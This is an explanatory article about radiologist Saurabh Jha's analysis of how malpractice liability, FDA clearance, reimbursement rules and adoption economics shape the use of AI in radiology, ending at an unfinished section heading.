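# Saurabh Jha on liability, payment and regulation in radiology AI

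## Saurabh Jha and the forecast that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years. He also said "It might be 10 years", a hedge that The New Republic prints and some retellings leave out.

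The ten years have passed, and American hospitals cannot find enough radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 radiology job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than sixty days. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year.

Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began writing about AI in radiology the same year Hinton made his remark. He argues that the use of AI in radiology depends only partly on the quality of the software, and that courts, insurers and regulators decide much of the rest.

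### The forecast and the shortage

The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about technology from his advice about the workforce. Hinton had the expertise to predict that software would take over the diagnostic task, but whether medical schools should therefore stop producing radiologists depends on many things outside that expertise, such as what other work radiologists do. Hinton has since conceded some of this. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

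The forecast may have put students off for a while. Wachter writes in *Premature Autopsy* that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of American radiology residency (specialist training) places in 2020, and that the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled by 2024. But that dip does not easily explain the shortage. Yale researchers, cited in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, found that residency positions rose by a third between 2010 and 2025, from 1,090 to 1,449. The number of practising radiologists grew 12% between 2010 and 2022, only a little faster than the population, so the number per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5.

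Radiologists are also leaving at a higher rate. The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, puts yearly attrition at 1.1% in 2014 and 2.5% in 2022, and expects the gap between supply and demand to stay about the same if nobody acts. Because of this gap, patients wait for their results. According to Imaging Technology News' *Study Reveals Imaging Interpretation Turnaround Time Continues to Rise* (2026), the time between scan and interpretation rose 27% from 2023 to 2024 across 2.9 million outpatient studies billed to Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

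Some economists doubt that demand has outrun supply. In a 2026 article in JAMA Health Forum, David Cutler of Harvard and colleagues argued that declining use of imaging had let the United States manage without more radiologists. The Neiman Institute, the College's research arm, replied that the article relied on a study of the years 2003 to 2016, when Medicare was also changing how it counted imaging services (Gonzalez 2026, *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*). The institute is not neutral, but its point about the dates is a good one, and Vijay Rao, a coauthor of the older study, makes it too.

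A shortage of radiologists is a poor measure of how well software reads scans, because hospitals could have good software but be unable to use it without a radiologist's signature. Most of Jha's later writing concerns that possibility.

### Jha's career

Jha told Diagnostic Imaging that he had wanted to be a particle physicist but was intimidated by Maxwell's equations and chose medicine instead. He started out in surgery, then realised he liked to diagnose problems and let others fix them. He took his medical degree in London in 1997, trained as a surgeon in Britain and worked in what he calls, in a University of Pennsylvania biography, a remote outpost in Australia. He then moved to the United States and retrained in radiology at Penn. His Penn faculty page also lists a master's degree in health policy research from 2012. He is now professor of radiology and chief of cardiovascular imaging,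 according to Penn Medicine's *Saurabh Jha, MD*.

Jha's interest in law and money predates his interest in AI. In a 2014 piece in the British Medical Journal, he attacked the diagnostic culture of "rule out", in which doctors order scans to exclude unlikely diseases. The same year he coauthored a study of whether list prices for imaging are lower in states that cap some malpractice damages. He has also written for the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, and for general readers in the health news outlet STAT and on The Health Care Blog. He has led a team that took AI-enabled chest X-rays to Everest Base Camp for the local Sherpa communities.

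### From scan to signed report

A radiologist's work on a scan can begin before the images exist. After another doctor orders the scan, the radiologist may review the order and change the protocol, which is how the technologist will run the scanner. The images then go into a queue.

Jha (2024), in *Who will be the Third Umpire*, divides the interpretation of images into detection, such as spotting a nodule in the lung, and inference, such as working out whether the nodule is malignant. Inference in particular depends on facts that are not in the image. Wachter recalls a chest radiologist in the early years of AIDS who would call a faintly smudged film normal for one patient and Pneumocystis pneumonia, a common fatal complication of the disease, for another, depending on who the patient was. To judge a mass in the pancreas on today's CT, a radiologist may also have to compare it with an ultrasound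 from four months ago or an MRI from two years ago, and allow for the different machines and intervals.

The radiologist then writes and signs a report that describes the findings and what they probably mean. The signature makes the report final and makes a named doctor responsible for it. The radiologist often then phones the treating doctors, and also teaches trainees. Reading images takes less than half of a radiologist's time, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Gans, drawing on the same essay, puts it at about a third.

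Software can enter this sequence as assistive AI, whose output a radiologist reviews before signing, or as autonomous AI, which issues a result that no radiologist has reviewed. The same program, with the same accuracy, could in principle do either, but payment, regulation and liability differ greatly between the two.

### Payment, clearance and malpractice

American insurers generally pay for radiology study by study. The charge usually has a technical part, for the scanner and the staff who run it, and a professional part, for the doctor's interpretation. Medicare works out the professional fee by giving each type of examination a number of relative value units, more for complex work and fewer for simple work, and multiplying:

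fee = relative value units × dollars per unit

Payment is adjusted for local costs. An abdominal CT brings in several times as much as a chest X-ray, and a radiologist who reads more studies brings in more money. Half an hour on the telephone with a surgeon usually brings in nothing extra.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the latter being the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. A hospital that let software alone issue the report would save the radiologist's time but could lose the fee.

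A company must first get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates radiology software as a medical device, to market its product for a stated use, such as finding blood clots in the lungs on CT. Wachter reports that companies have generally had to seek approval one diagnosis at a time, and that each approval takes many months and sometimes costs more than $1 million. He also describes a demonstration attended by Miriam Bredella, a bone radiologist at New York University, in which the software correctly found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone. The company's representative explained that nobody had trained the software on the fracture it missed.

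FDA clearance does not require hospitals to buy a product or insurers to pay for it, and it does not by itself determine who is liable for a mistake. Clearance to assist a radiologist is also not permission to replace one. Radiology accounts for over three-quarters of all the AI devices that the FDA has cleared, according to Seth in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, but permission to work alone is much rarer. Works in Progress describes regulators and insurers as reluctant to approve or cover fully autonomous models.

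Malpractice liability is the legal duty of a clinician or hospital to compensate a patient harmed by negligent care. A patient who sues must prove four things. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest CT and fails to mention a small nodule, and two years later the patient is found to have advanced lung cancer.

- **Duty.** The radiologist owed this patient care. Agreeing to read the scan is normally enough, even if the two never met.
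- **Breach.** The radiologist fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done. Missing something is not automatically a breach, since competent radiologists miss things, and each side will call experts to argue over whether this nodule was one that a colleague would have caught.
- **Causation.** The omission made a difference. If the cancer had already spread when the patient had the first scan, an accurate report might have changed nothing.
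- **Harm.** The patient suffered an actual injury, such as a shorter life or harsher treatment.

All four questions are about a person's conduct, and the signature on the report identifies that person. If a program replaces the radiologist, the second question becomes hard to answer, because there is no settled idea of what a reasonably competent algorithm would have detected. *Intersection of artificial intelligence and medicine* (2020), a legal analysis of AI in mammography, already treated errors by machine learning tools as exposing gaps in the malpractice model.

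### "Information specialists"

Jha first set out his position in JAMA in November 2016, with Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Translational Science Institute in California. It was more about what radiologists should want to do than about law. Jha and Topol expected machines to take over some reading, and advised radiologists to hand it over willingly and keep the difficult work. Freiherr (2017), in *Must Radiologists Be Prepared To Delegate ... To Smart Machines?*, gives their two examples of "cognitively simple tasks": CT screening for lung cancer, and the portable chest X-ray in intensive care, which doctors order to check that lines are in the right place.

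The article's more radical proposal was to merge radiology and pathology into one specialty, whose members Jha and Topol called "information specialists". Pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, also extract medical information from images, and had already automated some of their duller work. According to AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?*, AI would search the images, and the specialist would interpret the important results, advise on whether the patient needed another test, and guide the treating doctor. Training would shift from pattern recognition towards data science and genomics. Jha and Topol thought one specialist could handle screening for an entire African town.

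Jha and Topol took the idea further in the Journal of the American College of Radiology in February 2018, in an article that AuntMinnie also summarised. They argued that until AI was ready, radiologists should pass portable X-rays to "lower-cost providers, such as technologists". If AI came to read head CTs and scans for lung clots, trainees would need to read fewer of them and would not have to read them as well as their predecessors did. They would spend the freed time learning about other sources of information and, later, in joint consultations with clinicians and their patients. Jha and Topol wanted the change to begin at once so that it could produce results in fifteen years, by 2033.

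Part of this has held up well. Wachter, writing a decade after the first article, names screening for a single disease as the area where AI tools have had the biggest impact, and lung cancer screening was one of the two tasks that Jha and Topol had picked. The rest of the plan conflicts with payment rules. If a technologist has the last word on a portable X-ray, no physician has performed the final read, so Medicare will not pay for one. If the technologist overlooks a misplaced tube, the patient's lawyer will ask which doctor was supposed to be supervising. A radiologist could solve both problems by signing the technologist's report, but signing responsibly requires looking at the film, which removes most of the saving. The joint consultation involves no new scan to bill for.

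Jha and Topol did foresee resistance to the merger, and listed the two specialties' separate reimbursement among the reasons for it. In his later work such obstacles move to the centre:

- March 2020: *Can you sue an algorithm for malpractice?*, in STAT, on who is liable when AI misses a pneumonia.
- 2020: an essay for the Wharton School, Penn's business school, on the market for radiology algorithms.
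- 2021: a counterpoint to his own scepticism, arguing that AI could take over radiologists' work by degrees.
- 2023: *Algorithms at the Gate*, in JAMA, on radiology's dilemma over adopting AI.
- May 2024: an interview that Fortune (2024) carried, in which he held that only an extremely accurate algorithm would let radiologists step away.
- 2024: the *Third Umpire* editorial, in the National Medical Journal of India, on whether AI or the radiologist should have the final say.
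- 2026: a podcast interview for Pushkin, on why AI has yet to make radiologists faster.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospital system, has said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth, who writes from Rad AI, a company that sells reporting software to radiologists, quotes Katz but disagrees, arguing that software does not yet replicate judgment. Seth also notes that health system leaders who make such claims add that regulations would have to allow it. If Katz is right about the software, what else would have to change before a hospital could do without radiologists?

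## A missed pneumonia: who is sued when AI reads the X-ray

Radiology Business (2026) reported Mitchell Katz's remark under a headline that called him ready to replace radiologists with AI. Katz said New York could do so "if we are ready to do the regulatory challenge", a condition that Boles Blogs quotes in full.

In a STAT essay of March 2020, Jha imagines an "Innovative Care Hospital" that uses AI instead of radiologists to interpret chest X-rays, hoping to cut labour costs and work more efficiently. The AI performs well, but for unknown reasons it misses an obvious pneumonia, and the patient dies of septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by severe infection. Jha asks who will get sued and answers that it depends.

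Because the pneumonia was obvious, nobody at Innovative Care could argue that a competent radiologist might have missed it too. The family would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient. The rest of the dispute is mostly about which party has to pay.

### AI that the hospital built

In the simplest case, the hospital wrote the software itself. Jha thinks it would then be liable through enterprise liability, which holds the hospital as an organisation responsible for harm done there. Healthcare IT News' *Can AI be held liable for mistaken diagnoses?* quotes his reasoning that no law obliges the hospital to have radiologists oversee the AI, but that by removing them it "assumes the risk of letting AI fly solo".

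The family's lawyer could avoid arguing about how the algorithm works and instead attack the decision to remove the radiologists. If the court wanted to judge the reading itself, it would need a standard. In an article discussed by the law firm Reed Smith, Jonathan Mezrich asks whether an autonomous program should have to match a "reasonably prudent radiologist" or a "reasonably prudent algorithm". The choice could decide this case. Any prudent radiologist would have seen the pneumonia, but under the algorithm standard the hospital could point to its program's good overall record and argue that every program misses something.

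### AI that the hospital bought

If the hospital bought the AI, the family could also sue the vendor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Physician viewpoint*, Jha expected that a court would first have to rule on whether FDA approval protects the vendor, which is a question of federal preemption. In 1976 Congress barred states from setting requirements for medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and a successful lawsuit under state law can amount to such a requirement. The Supreme Court settled much of how this rule applies in two cases.

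The first, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), concerned a pacemaker that had reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Court allowed the lawsuit. The second, *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), concerned a balloon catheter that burst while doctors were using it to open a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, a much more demanding process in which the FDA examines the safety and effectiveness of the device itself. The Court held 8 to 1, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, that this approval blocked the claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, the ruling covers state claims of strict liability, implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing, manufacturing, labelling and sale, wherever they would add to the federal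 requirements.

The Court reconciled the two cases by saying that the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety", as Gibson Dunn (2008) reported. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, explains that 510(k) clearance creates no federal requirements specific to the device, so a state lawsuit has none to conflict with.

Most radiology AI takes the 510(k) route, so under Lohr, vendors of the assistive AI that hospitals mostly buy could probably not use FDA clearance to block a lawsuit. Innovative Care's program is different because it works without a radiologist and might have no equivalent on the market. Its vendor might need premarket approval, which would protect it under Riegel, or might use the de novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Simon, Shachar and Cohen (2024), in *Innovating Preemption or Preempting Innovation?*, point out that the Supreme Court has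 never decided how preemption applies to de novo devices. Jha's uncertainty is therefore better founded for autonomous AI than for the products radiologists use today.

Some lawyers want the protection to be narrower. Jha had noted that some algorithms reach the market by an expedited path, and that this could affect how a court treats them. Johnson (2026), in *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?*, argues that companies should not get both fast review and immunity from lawsuits, because they would then have less reason to build their own systems for managing risk.

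Preemption protects the maker of a device but not the hospital that used it. If the vendor won on this point, Innovative Care would have to defend the family's lawsuit alone.

### Software that changes after review

Jha had another reason to doubt that FDA approval would protect vendors. He wrote that algorithms "learn and evolve", so a program that has read X-rays for a year is no longer the one the FDA examined. Bexis (2019) had raised the same concern a year earlier, on a blog about drug and device law. He argued that preemption holds for AI as long as the FDA requires premarket approval and the Supreme Court stands by Riegel, but asked whether the regulation of self-modifying software would be rigorous enough to support preemption.

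This has mattered less in radiology than Jha expected. Companies generally lock their algorithms before sale, so the program does not learn from the hospital's X-rays and gives the same output for the same image until the company issues a new version. A significant change can require another FDA review, unless the agency has agreed in advance to a plan for such changes.

A locked program can still get worse. The hospital may buy a new scanner or start to see different patients, and the software will not adapt, so somebody has to notice the decline. Jha thought the first major lawsuit would decide whether vendors or users were responsible for continuous improvement. There is already a hint that hospitals could be. In Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta, which did not involve AI, patients sued the hospital, alleging that it had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

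### The courts so far

That case comes from the best available review of the subject, Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024). They went through 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, inside and outside medicine. Few of them involved AI in the modern sense, and the courts did not clearly distinguish it from ordinary software.

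Mello and Guha found that patients who sue developers struggle when they cannot identify a specific design defect. Patients have to show how and why the software made an error, not only that it made one, and most states also require them to describe a reasonable, safer alternative design. The AI Jha describes missed the pneumonia "for unknown reasons", so a claim against the vendor could fail.

The case closest to his hypothetical is Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems, from 2023. A heart-screening program wrongly reported a normal result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial because they had allegedly failed to scrutinise the result or reach the right answer independently. But it dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer,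 partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision and the developer was not a healthcare provider under state law.

At Innovative Care, no physician made the final decision, so the vendor could not use the first of those arguments in the same way. A careful vendor would anticipate this and might refuse to license the program for use without a radiologist, or charge more for the risk.

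Another, older obstacle is whether software is a "product" at all. Product liability is attractive to patients because it is strict, meaning that the maker pays for harm from a defect even if it took every care. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that many courts have limited this rule to tangible things such as cars and drugs, but that some now apply it to software. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot and an underage user, a district court accepted claims about design faults, such as the alleged lack of age verification, and dismissed those based on what the chatbot had said. It is unclear how a court would treat a missed pneumonia, because the reading is an output, like the chatbot's sentences, but the family would argue that a flaw in the design produced it.

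Jha was waiting for a major radiology case, but none of the lawsuits that the Congressional Research Service selected concerns medical imaging. They are about wellness apps, chatbots, a temperature-screening kiosk and insurers that used AI to deny coverage. As of August 2026, courts had generally not made findings on the merits.

Sundholm (2025) thinks existing legal doctrines are poorly suited to harm from opaque AI. He proposes common enterprise liability, which lets courts treat several connected businesses as one. The family would then have less need to work out whether the vendor or the hospital had caused the error.

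### Deep pockets and insurance

Jha expected money to influence whom plaintiffs sue. They may prefer to sue a large hospital rather than a small start-up funded by venture capital, because the start-up may be unable to pay. Malpractice payments are large enough for this to matter. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an average radiology payment of $344,197 for 2010 to 2025, compared with about $184,000 for the two decades before, based on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of radiology claims, compared with 27.6% in other specialties.

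A hospital can shift some of the cost to the developer by contract. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use the competition among AI companies to demand that the developer pay for errors in the model's output while the hospital pays for misuse. They also suggest requiring the developer to carry a minimum level of insurance, because a start-up might otherwise be unable to pay what it promised.

The hospital's own insurance might not cover the claim. Some malpractice insurers have begun to exclude readings that no physician has reviewed, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for several types of liability policy. It is unclear how common such exclusions are in hospital policies. If Innovative Care's policy had one, the hospital would have to compensate the family out of its own funds. It would have to weigh that risk against the savings on radiologists'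 salaries before letting AI read X-rays without physician review.

### The doctor who did not use AI

Jha also thought that a doctor could be sued for leaving AI switched off if it would have helped the patient. He predicted that once enough radiologists used AI, reading chest X-rays, mammograms or head CTs without it would seem "old-fashioned and dangerous", and radiologists would adopt it partly as defensive medicine.

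This is possible because the standard of care depends on what competent colleagues do. In a later interview for MDedge's *When could you be sued for AI malpractice?*, Jha gave the example of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If AI became part of the standard of care for finding these clots, a radiologist who didn't use it and missed one could be at legal risk. "We're not at that stage yet," he added.

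### What mock jurors decided

With so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein and his colleagues ran the main experiment on radiology, published in NEJM AI in 2025 and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each of the 1,334 American adults who took part read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Cheng and Shroff, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025). Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

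The researchers assigned people at random to one of five versions. In one there was no AI. In the others the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| Version of the case | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
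|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were considerably harsher on the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, the radiologist gained little, and the difference between 50% and 56.3% could easily be chance.

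Error rates helped the radiologist a lot in the brain bleed case. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume "AI is magic" and become more forgiving once they know that it makes mistakes. The figures may also have served as evidence, since overruling an alarm is more reasonable when it is false half the time. In the lung cancer case, however, the error rates moved opinion by only six or seven percentage points. With about 136 people in each group, that could also be chance, so a defence lawyer should probably not count on them.

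The same team's second experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects liability. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. The AI flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

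The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* compares two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. After the single reading, 106 of 142 people (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after the double reading. The 53% is close to the 56.3% from the earlier experiment's version with no AI, so the extra reading seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. It also takes the radiologist more time. Nobody yet knows whether a double reading would help when the AI misses the bleed as well.

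Real jurors hear experts from both sides, see the images, argue with one another and have to agree on a verdict, whereas these participants read a short text and answered alone. Most malpractice cases never reach a jury because the parties settle, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes. So the 75% is not an estimate of how often radiologists would lose in court. The comparisons are more trustworthy than the percentages. Participants were randomly assigned versions that differed in only one or two details, so those details must have caused the large differences, at least for people reading vignettes.

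Similar findings by other researchers are also reassuring. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults a case in which AI recommended a treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study with new participants, including 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The case involved the dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer.

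On a reasonableness scale from 1 to 7, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to physicians who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to those who rejected it. German physicians gave averages of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, physicians who accepted the advice and those who rejected it got about the same ratings. The effect is modest, since even the lowest average was above the midpoint of the scale, and the decision concerned a drug dose rather than an X-ray. But physicians again fared worse when they rejected advice that later looked right.

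### Defensive use

These results support one part of Jha's prediction better than the other, because they give radiologists a reason to go along with AI once it has flagged something. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's coauthors, said in Penn State's account, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The cautious response is to report the finding and recommend another scan. Baird points out that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, while everyone shares the cost.

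Bernstein's experiments do not show that fear of lawsuits will make radiologists adopt AI. A radiologist who thought only about these jurors might prefer not to have it, because it helped the defence little when it agreed with the radiologist and hurt the defence considerably when it disagreed. Jha's argument depends on jurors blaming a radiologist for working without a tool that colleagues use, which neither experiment tested. Nor did they include a hospital with no radiologist, so they do not show how a jury would treat Innovative Care.

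There is less evidence on what radiologists actually do. In one experiment described by The ICE Community, incorrect AI suggestions swayed radiologists more when the AI's output would stay on the permanent record than when it would be deleted, as one would expect if they were worried about a lawyer reading it later. But in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only 2 of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. They could still defer to a tool they distrust, but nothing in the survey suggests they are eager to. Tinglong Dai, who models how doctors decide whether to use AI, also found that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from using it. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), his models predicted that doctors would turn to AI least when they are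 unsure of the best treatment.

Jha thought AI would become to radiologists what Dr Watson was to Sherlock Holmes, "a trusted, albeit overzealous, assistant". He ended the essay by predicting that the courts would keep the two "tethered to each other, granting neither complete autonomy". Judges have so far done little to bring this about directly. But a hospital that removes its radiologists still has to worry about its insurer, its contract with the vendor and a possible jury trial, and a radiologist who overrules the AI has to worry about a jury trial too.

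## Who pays for radiology AI, and who gains from fewer radiologists

Even if every question about lawsuits were settled, a hospital would still need a financial reason to use AI. Jha examined this in a 2020 essay for the Wharton School, written with Ulysses Isidro, then a student of medicine and business at Penn. Isidro and Jha (2020) open with the 2019 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America in Chicago, where the organisers had put the AI vendors in the basement. AI start-ups had raised more than $500 million in a few years but had not convinced most radiologists that they needed AI.

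### Many sellers and few buyers

Isidro and Jha divide the industry into producers, distributors and customers. The producers were mostly start-ups, and most of their programs detected a particular problem, such as bleeding in the brain. Some were meant to save time by moving urgent scans up the queue or measuring nodules. A few changed the scanning itself, shortening an MRI or lowering the radiation dose of a CT without spoiling the image.

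Distributors spared hospitals from installing each AI program separately. Online marketplaces, which Isidro and Jha compare to an app store, offered algorithms from many companies. Makers of scanners and of PACS, the systems on which radiologists view images, also sold other companies' AI. Marketplaces depended on a share of what customers paid, but those customers, mainly radiologists, were buying little.

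The pandemic was part of the reason, because it had left hospitals and radiology groups with less to invest. Vendors had also shown little financial return, and neither Medicare nor private insurers paid for the use of AI. Isidro and Jha did not expect that to change soon, because there was no robust evidence that AI improved quality or cut costs. They accepted that some radiologists feared for their jobs, but thought a bigger barrier was "the fear that AI will slow them down".

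For a radiology practice, the calculation is roughly:

gain per scan = extra fee + value of time saved − price of the software

Suppose the software marks lung nodules on chest CTs. The radiologist signs for the whole scan, so she still has to read all of it, including the heart and the bones. She also has to decide whether each mark is a nodule or something else, such as a blood vessel seen end-on. If checking the marks takes longer than the searching the software saves her, the scan takes longer to read, and with no extra fee the practice would lose money even if the software were free. A patient whose cancer the software catches early may benefit greatly, but the practice earns nothing extra from that.

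Radiologists still describe this problem. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiology down because somebody has to sort true detections from false ones. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology group in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, "I have to make more decisions every single day because of the AI."

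The economic case is better for scanner software, since a faster MRI lets a hospital scan and bill for more patients in a day. RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* lists faster MRI among the clearest economic benefits, along with systems that track whether patients have had their follow-up scans, which are also billable. It also describes a review by Isabel Molwitz and colleagues, who found that only 1% of 1,879 AI studies quantified economic outcomes. In a second review, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*, nearly all of 31 economic studies found their AI tool cost-effective. Fewer than half had counted the cost of adopting it, and the rest are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to buy.

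### What insurers pay for

Medicare had paid for image-reading software before. Deena Mousa recounts in Works in Progress that from 2001 it gave radiologists $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used computer-aided diagnosis, an early form of such software. By 2010 they used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics, the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018, two years before Isidro and Jha wrote. A small fee had apparently helped to spread software that did little for patients, so insurers had good reason to ask for evidence before paying for such software again.

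Stroke was an early exception. Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, so a hospital normally earns nothing extra for using a costly new technology, but Medicare can grant a temporary add-on payment. According to AuntMinnie's *Can radiology AI save itself?*, such payments increased sales for a few AI companies. AI for stroke can also be worth buying even if it saves the radiologist no time, because treatment has to start quickly and moving the right scan to the front of the queue can prevent disability.

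In 2026 Medicare approved an add-on payment for a broader product, Aidoc's software for checking body CTs for a range of urgent findings. Hospitals that use it can claim the payment for three years from October 2026, according to the company's announcement, carried in Imaging Technology News as *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The payment covers only inpatients in traditional Medicare.

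A product usually needs a billing code to secure lasting payment. The American Medical Association maintains the main list of codes, known as CPT. New technologies often start with a temporary Category III code, which many insurers do not cover, and may later get a permanent Category I code. Hall (2026) writes in *The Reading Room Podcast* that the FDA has cleared hundreds of radiology algorithms, but few have Category I codes. Lauren Nicola, a radiologist whom Hall interviewed, says one reason is that Medicare already pays radiologists to find lung nodules as part of the fee for a chest CT and does not want to pay twice.

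The same objection applies to most of the detection software start-ups were selling in 2020. Software that takes measurements has done better. Nicola says in Diagnostic Imaging's *Where We Are Seeing Traction with AI Reimbursement for Quantitative Algorithms* (2026) that it is gaining reimbursement through Medicare's hospital outpatient payments.

The clearest example is coronary plaque analysis, which uses a CT to estimate how much fatty deposit has built up in the arteries of the heart. Private insurers began to cover it in October 2025, and it got a Category I code in January 2026. According to figures from the market-data company MedScout, reported in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), the analysis appeared in 1.90% of claims for CT scans of the coronary arteries in the last quarter of 2025 and 7.09% in the second quarter of 2026. The number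 of sites billing for it rose from 345 to 865. Use had stayed at roughly 1% for much of 2025, so payment is the obvious explanation for the jump, although the insurance coverage and the new code came too close together to separate their effects.

The 2027 CPT list has 299 new codes, of which ten are for AI, though not all ten concern imaging (Twenter 2026, *AMA releases CPT 2027 code set with 299 new codes*). Most radiology AI products probably still have no code. In an informal random sample of ten, only one had a code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human work. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, because one in ten is statistically compatible with a true share from under 1% to about 45%.

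### How many radiologists use AI

Estimates of adoption differ partly because they count different things.

| Year | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 48% | Radiologists who use AI at all | Works in Progress |
| 2025 | About 30% | US radiologists who use AI routinely | Issue Number One |
| 2026 | "Roughly half" | US radiologists who use AI in some capacity | Seth |
| 2026 | More than 2,100 | US hospitals with software from one company, Qure.ai | Issue Number One |

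A radiologist who uses one program on an occasional head CT counts toward the 48% but perhaps not the 30%. A hospital counts in the last row even if most of its radiologists never open the software. None of the figures is the share of radiology practices that have bought AI. The share using AI at all seems to have barely changed between 2024 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that adoption has stalled, because Seth works for a vendor and gives only a round number.

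Those who use radiology AI are not always satisfied with it. Mousa cites a 2025 survey in which only 19% of respondents who had started piloting or deploying radiology AI reported a high degree of success. Issue Number One reports that in a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70% of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46% said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations.

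Isidro and Jha had warned that the market was "at risk of extinction or irrelevance". The market has survived, with the FDA approving 253 AI-enabled radiology devices in the latest year alone, when only 25 were on the American market in 2016. The risk of irrelevance is harder to dismiss. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, which models radiologists' work task by task, predicts that the detection and triage algorithms now on the market will have a minimal effect on workload. It predicts a larger effect from tools that draft reports or take over whole studies.

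Eliot Siegel, a radiologist at the University of Maryland, told RSNA that triage and basic detection will become standard features of PACS and reporting systems. If he is right, many of the companies that sell this software separately will not survive. Isidro and Jha also expected many start-ups to fail and larger companies to buy others.

### A takeover by degrees

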